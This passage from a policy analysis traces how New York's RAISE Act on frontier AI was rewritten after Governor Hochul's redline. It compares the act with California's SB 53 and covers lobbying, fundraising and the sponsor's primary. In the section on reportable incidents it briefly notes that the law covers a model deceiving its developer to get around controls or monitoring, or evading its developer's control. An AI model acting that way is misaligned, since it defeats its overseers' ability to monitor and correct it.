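The coalition had a point in principle. Universities are under less pressure to rush a product to market, so the sponsors' argument about competition applies less to them. But a thief who stole a powerful model from a university could do as much damage with it as with one stolen from a company.

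### Differing state rules and the threat to leave

The coalition also accused New York of trying to regulate developers across the country, even those without direct business ties to the state. This criticism was fair in May, because the March text did not limit the bill's geographic reach. The June bill required a link to New York, but developers usually offer the same model nationwide, and MultiState still expected the bill to create a de facto national standard.

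Bores agreed that a patchwork of state laws would be a problem, telling Tech Brew that it would not be good if "50 states have 50 different rules forever". He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He wanted states to try different rules and Congress to adopt the best ones. He said a state could correct its mistakes faster than Congress, which passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774.

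That is a good argument for acting before Congress does, but states may not learn much from each other. If a developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, there will be no states where it operates without those rules for comparison.

The first two states' laws, California's and New York's, did not create a patchwork of rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that New York's law "harmonizes directly with existing rules". The governor's rewrite is a large part of the reason, so this outcome is little evidence of how the June bill would have fit with California's law. Congress could still override some state AI laws. McGuireWoods describes a draft federal bill that would do so, but calls this preemption "important but limited".

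The threat to leave New York made little sense under the June bill, because the bill would still have covered a company that moved its offices to New Jersey unless it also stopped offering its model in New York. Bores noted that Wall Street hadn't moved to Delaware after New York adopted cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017 and broader data security rules in 2019. This doesn't prove that AI companies would have stayed, but giving up customers in the country's third-largest state economy to avoid writing a safety plan would have been expensive.

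The AI Alliance's version of the threat was more plausible. The group predicted that developers of free, open models would forbid New York companies to use them. A developer could do that by changing a license, and would lose no sales. This prediction and the broader one about withdrawal remain untested, since the June text was in force for about a week at most and the final law doesn't take effect until January.

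### The harms the bill left out

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, had the opposite complaint. Its associate director, Kate Brennan, told MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that the institute broadly supported efforts to hold large models accountable. But she thought a law covering only the most catastrophic harms overlooked the damage AI was already doing. Her examples included workplace surveillance, injuries among workers whose pace an algorithm sets, and the strain data centers put on local power grids.

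The June bill wouldn't have helped with these problems. Neither a warehouse injury nor a grid operator's struggle to supply a data center would have counted as a critical harm. But the bill's duties added to those in other laws and didn't limit anyone's existing rights, so it wouldn't have prevented New York from dealing with these problems separately.

Bores replied that he and his colleagues were doing this. He told Tech Brew that he had other bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and that colleagues had bills on the workforce. He thought a single bill on everything AI might do would make as little sense as a single bill on the economy, and could delay progress on issues where agreement was closer.

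This is a good reason to keep the RAISE Act narrow, but Brennan could fairly ask how many of the other bills had become law. According to MultiState, the Legislature passed four other AI bills in the same session, on rent-setting software, government use of AI, synthetic performers in advertisements, and people's rights over their own likenesses. The bill on government use would have protected public employees, teachers and university workers, but not warehouse workers at private companies, and none of the four dealt with data centers. In 2026 legislators were still holding hearings on AI in the workplace, which Gounardes attended, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gonzalez NYAIA Hearing Report* (2026).

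## Why did Governor Hochul try to replace the bill with California's law?

In October 2025, people close to the RAISE Act thought Governor Hochul was unlikely to veto it, because California had just adopted a similar law. They were more worried that she would weaken it, and Transformer reported that they expected serious negotiations within weeks. Hochul did not send written terms until December 9, and in them she crossed out the whole bill.

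### From December 8 to December 19

Hochul's office asked the Legislature for the bill on Monday, December 8, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, an article from City & State. That day she told reporters that New York was "an AI supportive state" and that it would be "devastating" if Washington took away governors' ability to protect their citizens, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). The Senate delivered it on Tuesday, and Hochul sent the Legislature a marked-up version that replaced the bill's entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53.

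Hochul's deadline was December 20, as Lapowsky reported. She had ten days from the bill's delivery, which the legislative record on Open States dates to Tuesday. City & State gave the deadline as December 19, apparently because it counted from Monday, when she asked for the bill.

By Thursday, City & State had obtained a copy of the draft, and Bloomberg Government had at least seen one (*NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025). A person who had read the draft told Lapowsky that the message was "Take it or leave it". On Thursday evening, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

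City & State's three sources said the two sides had hardly discussed a compromise since the redline arrived. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, so a veto looked likely if the draft was Hochul's final offer. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted Trump's order, Fox News reported.

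Bores told WRVO on December 16 that he was still talking to Hochul's office. They reached a deal on December 19, and Hochul signed the June bill the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). She had one day left to act on it. It isn't clear which side made the first concession. The agreed text still used California's law as its base, but the sponsors won faster incident reports, a new state office and a few other additions.

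Hochul explained her decision in a short memo, which BillTrack50 lists as Approval Memo 76. She objected that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She also wrote that she and the Legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). These clarifications amounted to a complete rewrite. By San Francisco Public Press's count, the amendment ran to 455 lines and was more than twice as long as the law it replaced.

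Hochul's complaint about specificity fits the bill's ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which lobbyists had been telling her was vague. But it doesn't explain why she also wanted to replace a $100 million computing threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, or a 72-hour deadline with one of 15 days, since those provisions were already specific.

### One standard for two states

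In public, Hochul mostly defended the rewrite as a way to match California. In her press release, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, had made the same case during the talks, telling City & State that if New York's framework resembled California's, the two states would have created the national standard that Congress hadn't. She told WRVO that every major technology company operates in both states.

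In June, the industry group NetChoice had asked Hochul to veto the bill, warning that it would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state rules. No state had a frontier AI law at the time, so the surest way to avoid a patchwork was for New York not to pass one either. Once California had acted, opponents who worried about differing rules could instead ask Hochul to sign a copy of California's law.

There is a reasonable case for replacing the bill with California's law. If two states define the same terms differently, a company has to write two sets of documents and train its staff in two reporting procedures. The extra work doesn't obviously make any model safer. The sponsors couldn't easily dismiss the idea, since they had talked about a de facto national standard when Newsom signed SB 53.

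An exact copy of California's SB 53 would have done very little. Lapowsky compared the idea with the technology industry's campaign for identical state privacy laws. A state that copies another's privacy law at least gives its own residents rights they didn't have. SB 53 puts duties on companies, which already had to comply with it because of California. Repeating it in New York would mainly have let a second attorney general punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the governor's draft and vetoing the bill. City & State pointed out that a shared standard would make stronger rules harder to pass later, which may have been part of its appeal to some companies.

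Hochul's demands in the talks are better evidence of her priorities than her statements in a press release. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors could not talk her office out of following California. Yet she gave way on the reporting deadline, one of the first differences a company's compliance staff would notice. She apparently cared more about sharing California's framework and definitions than about having identical duties. This fits a wish for uniformity fairly well, but it would also make sense if she mainly wanted to remove the release ban and found that California already had a law without one.

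### Fundraisers on both sides

Some critics thought Hochul was rewarding donors. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had both recently held fundraisers for her. San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that she traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Samuels. Conway had signed the investors' letter against the bill in May and was backing Leading the Future, the super PAC trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

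The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that drew well-known AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000 for her reelection campaign. Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul had let the bill linger to collect as much as possible from both sides. The delay is weak evidence for this, because New York governors routinely leave contentious bills until December.

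Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," which any governor's office would say. Both sides gave, but that would mean little if one gave ten times as much as the other, and the press reports include a total only for Bores's event. San Francisco Public Press says that Leading the Future donated to Hochul's campaign, but gives no amount. The other reports connect her only with Conway, one of Leading the Future's backers.

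Hochul's motives may not get easier to determine. In 2026 her campaign decided not to join New York's public financing program, which matches small donations with state money. By staying out, it also avoided a rule on disclosing fundraisers (Bragg and Garber, 2026, *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule*). The decision came after the RAISE Act deal, so it isn't evidence about her motives in December.

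The reporting on Tech:NYC gives some reason to doubt that Hochul simply did what her fundraisers asked. According to Dayen, a representative of the group told The New York Times that it wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and Hochul's draft did. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the June bill's wording, and Hochul's staff used none of it. Both accounts could be true, but if Tech:NYC had dictated the draft, it would presumably have kept the wording it liked. Copying all of SB 53 looks more like a decision by the governor's own staff, or a request from another lobbyist.

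Donations can influence policy without anyone agreeing to exchange money for a decision. A fundraiser gives its hosts time with the governor, and she may come to believe an argument she keeps hearing from people who are helping her. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish this from her deciding independently that New York should match California.

### The super PAC's first advertisement

Leading the Future and its affiliates had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections. One of the affiliates, Think Big, released the group's first advertisement against Bores the same week as the redline, saying that his bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The congressional primary was many months away. Lapowsky thought the timing suggested that the group was also trying to influence Hochul, who faced her own election in November 2026.

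One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." According to Fox News, Bores told Rolling Stone that he had seen the super PAC's campaign against him as "a message to the governor", and that its backers wanted her to worry about being the next target.

These are guesses about Hochul's state of mind, one from someone who disliked her draft and the other from the man the advertisement attacked. The advertisement also came rather late to explain the redline, which went out on Tuesday of that week. Hochul's staff had probably settled on California's text before then, although copying it wouldn't have taken long. She could have been worried earlier, since WIRED had reported in late November that the group was working to defeat Bores. But in the ten days after the redline, with the advertisement already out, she moved toward the sponsors' position. If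 she had been badly frightened, she would more likely have held firm or vetoed the bill.

### Trump's executive order

The executive order that Trump signed on December 11 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", but it didn't cancel any state law itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine set out two arguments the agencies might make against New York. One was that making developers publish safety plans forces them to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The other was that a company can't easily manage a model one way in New York and another way elsewhere, so the state would in effect be regulating commerce across the country, which the Constitution restricts. The firm also warned that the federal government might withhold money from states that kept such laws. Berman and Oberfield considered it an open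 question whether the lawsuits could succeed.

The prospect of Trump's executive order on AI might have prompted Hochul's redline, which she sent two days before he signed the order. Trump had said earlier that week that he would sign an order establishing "One Rulebook" for AI, and his allies had just failed to get a ban on state AI rules into the annual defense bill. WRVO reported that Hochul acknowledged the order was now part of her decision-making. The remarks it quotes are from December 8, the day before the redline.

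Matching California's law, SB 53, would have given New York some protection in court. Federal lawyers would find it harder to complain of a patchwork of state laws if the two states had nearly the same rules, and a judge who ruled against one law would cast doubt on the other. It wouldn't have helped much with the First Amendment argument, because SB 53 also makes companies publish safety documents. The release ban that Hochul removed was less exposed to that argument, since it restricted companies' conduct rather than requiring them to speak.

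The order also made a veto more awkward, because a Democratic governor who rejected an AI safety bill a week after Trump told states to stop regulating AI would have seemed to be obeying him. By signing, Hochul could present herself as defying him. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, stress that she signed only eight days after the order, and Berman and Oberfield call the signing "an ostensible act of defiance". Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). So the order probably made her more likely to sign something and gave her another reason to prefer California's text.

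### What Hochul did with other bills

Hochul's record suggests that she would have sought changes to the RAISE Act even if nobody had pressured her. In 2024 the Legislature passed the LOADinG Act, which regulates how state agencies use automated decision-making. She signed it only after chapter amendments had narrowed it significantly, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. Leading the Future did not exist then, and there was no SB 53 to copy. Technology companies also had much less reason to fight the LOADinG Act, because it mainly regulated the government.

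Around the time of the RAISE Act deal, Hochul vetoed a health data privacy bill that technology groups had called unworkable, so the sponsors couldn't safely treat the talk of a RAISE Act veto in December as a bluff. She did support some AI rules. The same month, she signed a bill requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers and another on digital copies of dead people.

Eleven months later, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously, and trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul called its approach "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all" and said it might violate free speech protections. She had made a similar complaint about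 the RAISE Act's breadth. This veto came on November 20, 2026, after the election, so worry about attack advertisements in that campaign can't explain it. It could still reflect the industry's influence, or just a dislike of broad rules for AI.

Hochul most likely wanted a narrower law than the Legislature had passed, and chose California's because she could defend it as a national standard. Lobbying probably contributed, as the industry had been asking her to make this change since the fall. The federal threat made California's law more attractive. The evidence that donors or the super PAC decided the matter is much weaker, consisting mainly of timing and the opinions of anonymous sources.

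Two news organizations saw the draft themselves, so there is little doubt about what it contained. But nobody outside the governor's office was in a position to know why she had proposed it, and most of the unnamed sources who described the talks seem to have favored the June bill. One told Lapowsky that the governor's side had "just let China off the hook" by dropping the clause on distilled models. Several outlets cited two or three sources each, and some may have been the same people.

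### Why both sides preferred a deal

Hochul's main advantage was the veto. The bill had passed in June with well over the two-thirds needed to override one, but legislators who vote for a popular bill won't necessarily vote later to override a governor of their own party. If a veto had stood, the sponsors would have had to start again in January with a new bill and the same opponents, and Congress might have acted before they finished. Bores would also have entered his congressional primary without the law he was best known for.

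The sponsors had a stronger position than the redline suggested. Hochul needed the Legislature's agreement to any change, and once she had called up the bill, she couldn't kill it just by waiting. The leaders of both chambers were also refusing to accept a plain copy of SB 53. Companies already had to follow that law in California, so the sponsors would have lost very little by turning down a copy, which made their threat to do so believable. To get a deal, Hochul had to offer something that California's law didn't have.

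Hochul gave up fairly little by agreeing to the additions. Developers would pay for the new office through fees, and only companies that broke the law more than once would face the higher fines. None of the additions restored the release ban, which lobbyists had been asking her to drop, or the computing threshold.

Vetoing the bill would have done Governor Hochul more political damage than replacing it. She was about to run for reelection, and bereaved parents had just written to her asking her to sign it. All week, her office had been telling reporters that New York was "leading with common-sense laws" on AI and that its approach should be "a model for the nation". Her office would have found that hard to say after she vetoed the state's main AI safety bill.

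The compromise let both Hochul and the bill's sponsors claim success. Hochul could say that New York had joined California in a common standard. Gounardes could tell City & State that the state had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores could say they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". These claims were compatible only because the new text was close to California's and slightly stricter. In a joint press release on the day of the signing, the sponsors described the law as it would be after the amendment and didn't mention that they had agreed to rewrite it. Gounardes was more open in January, when he told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but didn't consider it "the end of the conversation".

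Hochul took a small risk by signing first, since the June bill would take effect unchanged if the amendment wasn't law by March 19. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, said that failing to get the amendment through the legislature by then would mean "not doing our jobs correctly". Legislators finished in time, but Hochul signed the amendment eight days late.

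## What did the governor's amendments change, and what did the sponsors keep?

Hochul signed the chapter amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on March 27, 2026. According to BillSponsor, the Senate didn't send it to her until March 20, a day after the June text had apparently taken effect, so the short gap between the two versions wasn't entirely her doing. The amendment's text is now article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. Its definitions had not changed by mid-November, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026).

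The table compares four texts. The June bill comes from the New York State Senate, and the final law comes from the amendment as printed by the New York State Senate (2026). California's law comes from the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Hochul's draft never became a bill, so its column relies on press accounts from Transformer, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

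| Provision | June bill | Governor's draft | Final law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates | Same as final law |
| Release ban | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No | No |
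| Safety plan | Reasonable protections, with the testing procedure "in detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| What it must report | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | Incidents that have caused harm | Certain incidents that have caused harm, or a model dangerously deceiving its developer | Same as final law |
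| Deadline | 72 hours from learning of it or having grounds for a reasonable belief | 15 days, once an incident has definitely happened | 72 hours from determining it or having grounds for a reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No clause | No clause | No clause |
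| Overseeing body | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general; no outlet mentioned a new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues |

### What replaced the release ban

The final law drops the release ban and the June bill's general duty to have appropriate safeguards. Instead, a large developer must have a plan that explains how it decides which abilities would be dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does about the results, and it must follow that plan. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so the only limits are those the developer sets in its plan.

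The law can therefore still hold a company to a release ban, but only one the company has written for itself. If its plan promises not to release a model that fails a certain test, and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue it for breaking the plan. But the company can change the plan, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, it could drop the promise and release the model the same day, before publishing either. It would still have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessments by the time of the release, which would make it hard to do this without being noticed.

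City & State described what was left of the ban as a requirement to include a warning in the safety plan. That is roughly the effect for a model that does badly in its tests, although the test results go into a separate transparency report that accompanies each new model. IAPP reported that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing models. This understates the duty, because a large developer must have a published plan covering its frontier models whether or not it is about to release a model.

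Developers of open models gained the most from the ban's removal, because the ban would have burdened them more than companies that keep their models on their own servers. The final law lets a developer publish the weights of any model if doing so is consistent with the developer's own plan.

The amendments also removed the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan on request. The final law requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but gives no agency an express right to request it.

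### Stolen models and near misses

The sponsors won back the June bill's reporting deadline but not its list of reportable incidents, which had included near misses such as the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt.

The final law uses SB 53's much shorter list of reportable incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only listed incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Transformer wrote that the governor's language would require reports only after harm had occurred, which is right except in this case.

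Under the final law, a developer wouldn't have to tell New York if China stole its code, which was Bores's own example, unless the theft had led to someone's death or injury. This is probably what a source meant when telling Axios that the draft had dropped the requirement to report security incidents. The sponsors' statement on the signing, published by the New York State Senate, listed faster reporting among the law's advantages over California's, but didn't mention how many fewer events a company would have to report than under their own bill.

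The shorter list made the needless reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic had warned about less likely. But the negotiators could have kept the theft of a frontier model on the list without keeping the other items they cut, since nobody would consider such a theft trivial.

The final law's list is broader in one respect. A developer must file a report if it loses control of a model and a single person is injured, with no need to show a risk to a hundred people.

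### A company with $150 million in computing costs and no revenue

Suppose a startup spends $150 million on the final training run of a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, releases it, and has no revenue. The June bill would have treated this company as a large developer. Under the other three texts it is only a frontier developer, the category with lighter duties. (This assumes that Hochul's draft copied SB 53's rules for smaller companies, as a nearly word-for-word copy would.)

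| Duty | June bill | Governor's draft and SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | No | No |
| Hold back a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | None stated | None stated |

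The basic facts include the developer's website and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. The company doesn't have to assess catastrophic risks or publish any test results. It doesn't have to discuss those risks at all, but it can't make materially false or misleading statements about them.

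The last row of the table matters most. The final law's penalties section lists only violations by large developers, and the law firm Davis Polk also describes the attorney general's enforcement powers as applying to them. If the startup failed to report an incident, it would be breaking the law, but the law sets no fine for that. The attorney general might be able to use New York's general law against repeated illegality in business, but that case would be harder to bring than one under the June bill.

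For this company, California's law may well be stronger than New York's. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover legal fees. New York's final law has no similar protections.

If the startup belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue, it counts as large, because the final law adds up the revenue of companies under common control. A venture capital firm's minority stake normally wouldn't make the startup count as large. The startup's own revenue growth could, but only after a delay. A company that had no revenue in 2026 and took in $600 million in 2027 would become a large developer in January 2028, when its model might already have been on the market for more than a year.

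A commenter on Transformer's report objected that the danger depends on what a model can do and has little to do with profit. The objection is correct but incomplete, and startups such as Safe Superintelligence were the obvious beneficiaries.

The revenue test has some advantages, though. It covers a rich company that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $90 million, which the June bill missed. Revenue is also easier to check. The June bill let developers estimate their own computing costs from average cloud prices, but most companies with $500 million in sales already have accountants tracking their revenue.

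### Distilled models and smaller fines

A small model trained on a larger one's answers doesn't seem to be a changed version of the larger one, so under the final law most likely only the small model's own training counts toward the threshold. If so, a large developer could spend $20 million distilling its best model into a smaller, cheaper one that would fall outside the law, though it would have been a frontier model under the June bill.

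The big American companies' safety plans therefore no longer have to cover the cheaper models that many of their customers use, though the companies may cover them anyway.

The governor's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a repeat violation fell from 6 percent of revenue to 0.6 percent, and the share is smaller for larger companies. Berman and Oberfield called the stakes "modest", which seems fair, although neither version of the act has a rule for counting violations, and a court could presumably fine a company separately for failing to publish a plan and for misleading the public about it.

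The amendments also removed the attorney general's express power to seek a court order against a company that is breaking the law. The final law's enforcement section mentions only fines. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general may still be able to get such an order another way, but a company willing to pay $3 million to release a model would have less to fear than before.

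Berman and Oberfield also credit Hochul with allowing developers to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. The June bill already allowed this, in almost the same words.

### An incident on a Monday

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' clearest success. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and that the incident would also have counted under the June bill. The developer investigates and confirms the incident on January 11.

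| Text | Report due |
|---|---|
| June bill | Thursday, January 7, 10 a.m. |
| Governor's draft | Tuesday, January 26 |
| Final law | Thursday, January 7, 10 a.m. |
| SB 53 | Tuesday, January 19, or January 26 if discovery means confirmation |

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering." City & State read the California rule, and the governor's copy of it, as requiring a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. A company that read it this way could spend weeks investigating before the 15 days started, and if it never reached a conclusion, it would never have to report.

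New York's wording on reasonable belief rules out that option, and it depends on facts rather than anyone's state of mind. If engineers had the relevant facts at 10 a.m. on Saturday, and their managers accepted the obvious conclusion only on Monday, the report would arguably be due on Tuesday. Hochul's approval memo, which Berman and Oberfield quote, mentions only the 72 hours after a company's own determination. The statute and the sponsors' statement from the same day as the memo both include reasonable belief.

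Both SB 53 and the final law set a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The June bill had no separate rule for emergencies.

A company that operates in both states will have to be ready to meet New York's shorter deadline, and it would make sense to send California the same report at the same time. New York's rule would then speed up reporting in both states, although California couldn't enforce the shorter deadline.

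### "In detail"

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, incident response and the use of outside evaluators. The final law covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The sponsors counted this as a gain, but Morrison Foerster concluded that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks".

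No court has compared the two phrases, so both readings are possible. The added words could matter because these laws allow a company to be fined for breaking its own plan, which gives it a good reason to promise as little as possible. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes an example of the wording this produces, "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can't break that promise, because "may" doesn't commit it to anything. The sentence might count as describing the company's approach to outside evaluation, but it hardly explains in detail how the company handles it.

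New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a vague plan could itself be a violation. California's attorney general has the same power but a weaker standard. I don't expect two words to transform a company's safety plan, but the state can use them as a reason to reject a bad one.

### The new office

The new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and, from January 2028, publishes a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the law. Large developers pay the office's costs.

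The office's power to make rules may prove the most valuable thing the sponsors won. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make rules only about which federal reporting standards a company may follow instead of the state's. New York's office can make whatever rules it needs to implement the law, and it can consider new reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include providing information about what happened after an incident and sending safety plans to the office. The office could therefore restore some of the access to information that the attorney general lost, but not the release ban, because it can add only requirements about information.

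A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no such requirement. With this rule, the final law comes closer than the June bill did to the state approval that R Street's coalition had warned of. But the statute gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

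Two smaller changes also favor the state. Large developers in both states must submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it. New York's office also has more freedom to share incident reports with other government bodies, because it may consider the risk to trade secrets first, while California's agencies must "strongly consider" it. The sponsors called this expanded access to the reports, but the public still can't request them in either state.

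### What California's text added

Some of the language Hochul copied was stricter than the sponsors' own. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50, so the crash of a plane with 87 passengers, an example from the Assembly debate, would now meet it if the model caused the crash in one of the ways the law lists. Those ways now include a model evading the control of its developer or user, even if the same act by a person would not be a crime.

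The final law also gives the public more information about each model. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The June bill required detailed test records, which would be more useful to an expert than a summary, but developers could have kept them private.

The June bill's release ban applied to a company's internal use of its models. The final law defines deployment as making a model available to others, and relies on the safety plan and the regular summaries to cover internal use. The state will learn more about internal risks than it would have under the June bill, but it will have less power to act on them.

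### Was it watered down, or the strongest law in the country?

City & State called the result "watered down" in its headline, and in the same article Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country". The law drops or weakens most of the June bill's constraints on companies. It has no release ban, no general duty to maintain adequate safeguards, much smaller fines and a shorter list of incidents. The lower casualty threshold and the published test summaries are improvements, but they don't make up for the loss of all legal limits on risk.

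Gounardes was comparing the law with SB 53, the only comparable law in December 2025. New York's law matches or exceeds California's in every row of the first table, but the table leaves out whistleblowers, whom California protects much better. Large developers there must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suggest that New York omitted such protections because its general whistleblower law may already apply. California added its protections even though it also had a general whistleblower law.

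Outside experts mostly saw New York's law and SB 53 as similar. Berman and Oberfield thought New York's went no further in substance, while Phillips-Robins and Singer called the differences "minor but meaningful". The second judgment fits the texts better, because the reporting deadline and the rulemaking power are substantive differences. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP that both states' laws should be a starting point for legislation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. This is the best general argument for the compromise, though it supports SB 53 just as well.

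Gounardes's claim is no longer true in any case, because Illinois enacted a law requiring yearly outside audits on July 6, 2026, almost six months before New York's law takes effect. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says no other American jurisdiction requires them. Hochul's amendments didn't remove audits from New York's bill. The sponsors had already done so before either chamber voted, although the NYU Stern Center writes that New York passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it in negotiations.

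### Does a second law add anything?

New York's law adds few duties for companies already bound by California's SB 53. They have to report faster, write more detailed plans, register and pay fees, but they can otherwise publish largely the same documents for both states. Transformer had called the governor's draft "largely redundant" for this reason, and the objection still applies to most of the final text.

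Supporters can reply that New York now has its own enforcer. If California's attorney general is too busy to pursue a misleading safety plan, or settles for very little, New York's can bring a separate case and ask for up to $3 million for a violation after the first. New York's law would also remain in force if California repealed or weakened SB 53. Even if the duties are identical, a second enforcer is useful because a company has to satisfy both states' officials.

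The new office strengthens this reply a little. Jones Walker, a law firm, points to the Department of Financial Services' reputation for aggressively enforcing cybersecurity rules. But the office can impose penalties only for failing to register, correct false information in a disclosure statement or pay its fees. It has to rely on the attorney general to sue over a bad safety plan or a missing incident report.

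Both states also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither law explains how officials should analyze the incident reports and risk summaries they receive. A second enforcer will add little if it reads the same summaries and has no better way to check whether they are true.

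## Did the bill cost its sponsor a seat in Congress?

In October 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Jerry Nadler, who had been in the House since the 1990s, was retiring. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who won the seat.

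A month later, before Hochul had signed the bill, Leading the Future made Bores its first named target. The group is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). In *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the group wanted members of Congress to expect "complete political destruction" if they regulated AI.

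Bores lost on June 23, 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, is another Manhattan Assembly member, and he had supported the RAISE Act too.

### What the advertisements attacked

Leading the Future ran its campaign against Bores through an affiliate, Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page based on federal filings, shows that Leading the Future supplied $24.5 million of the roughly $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000.

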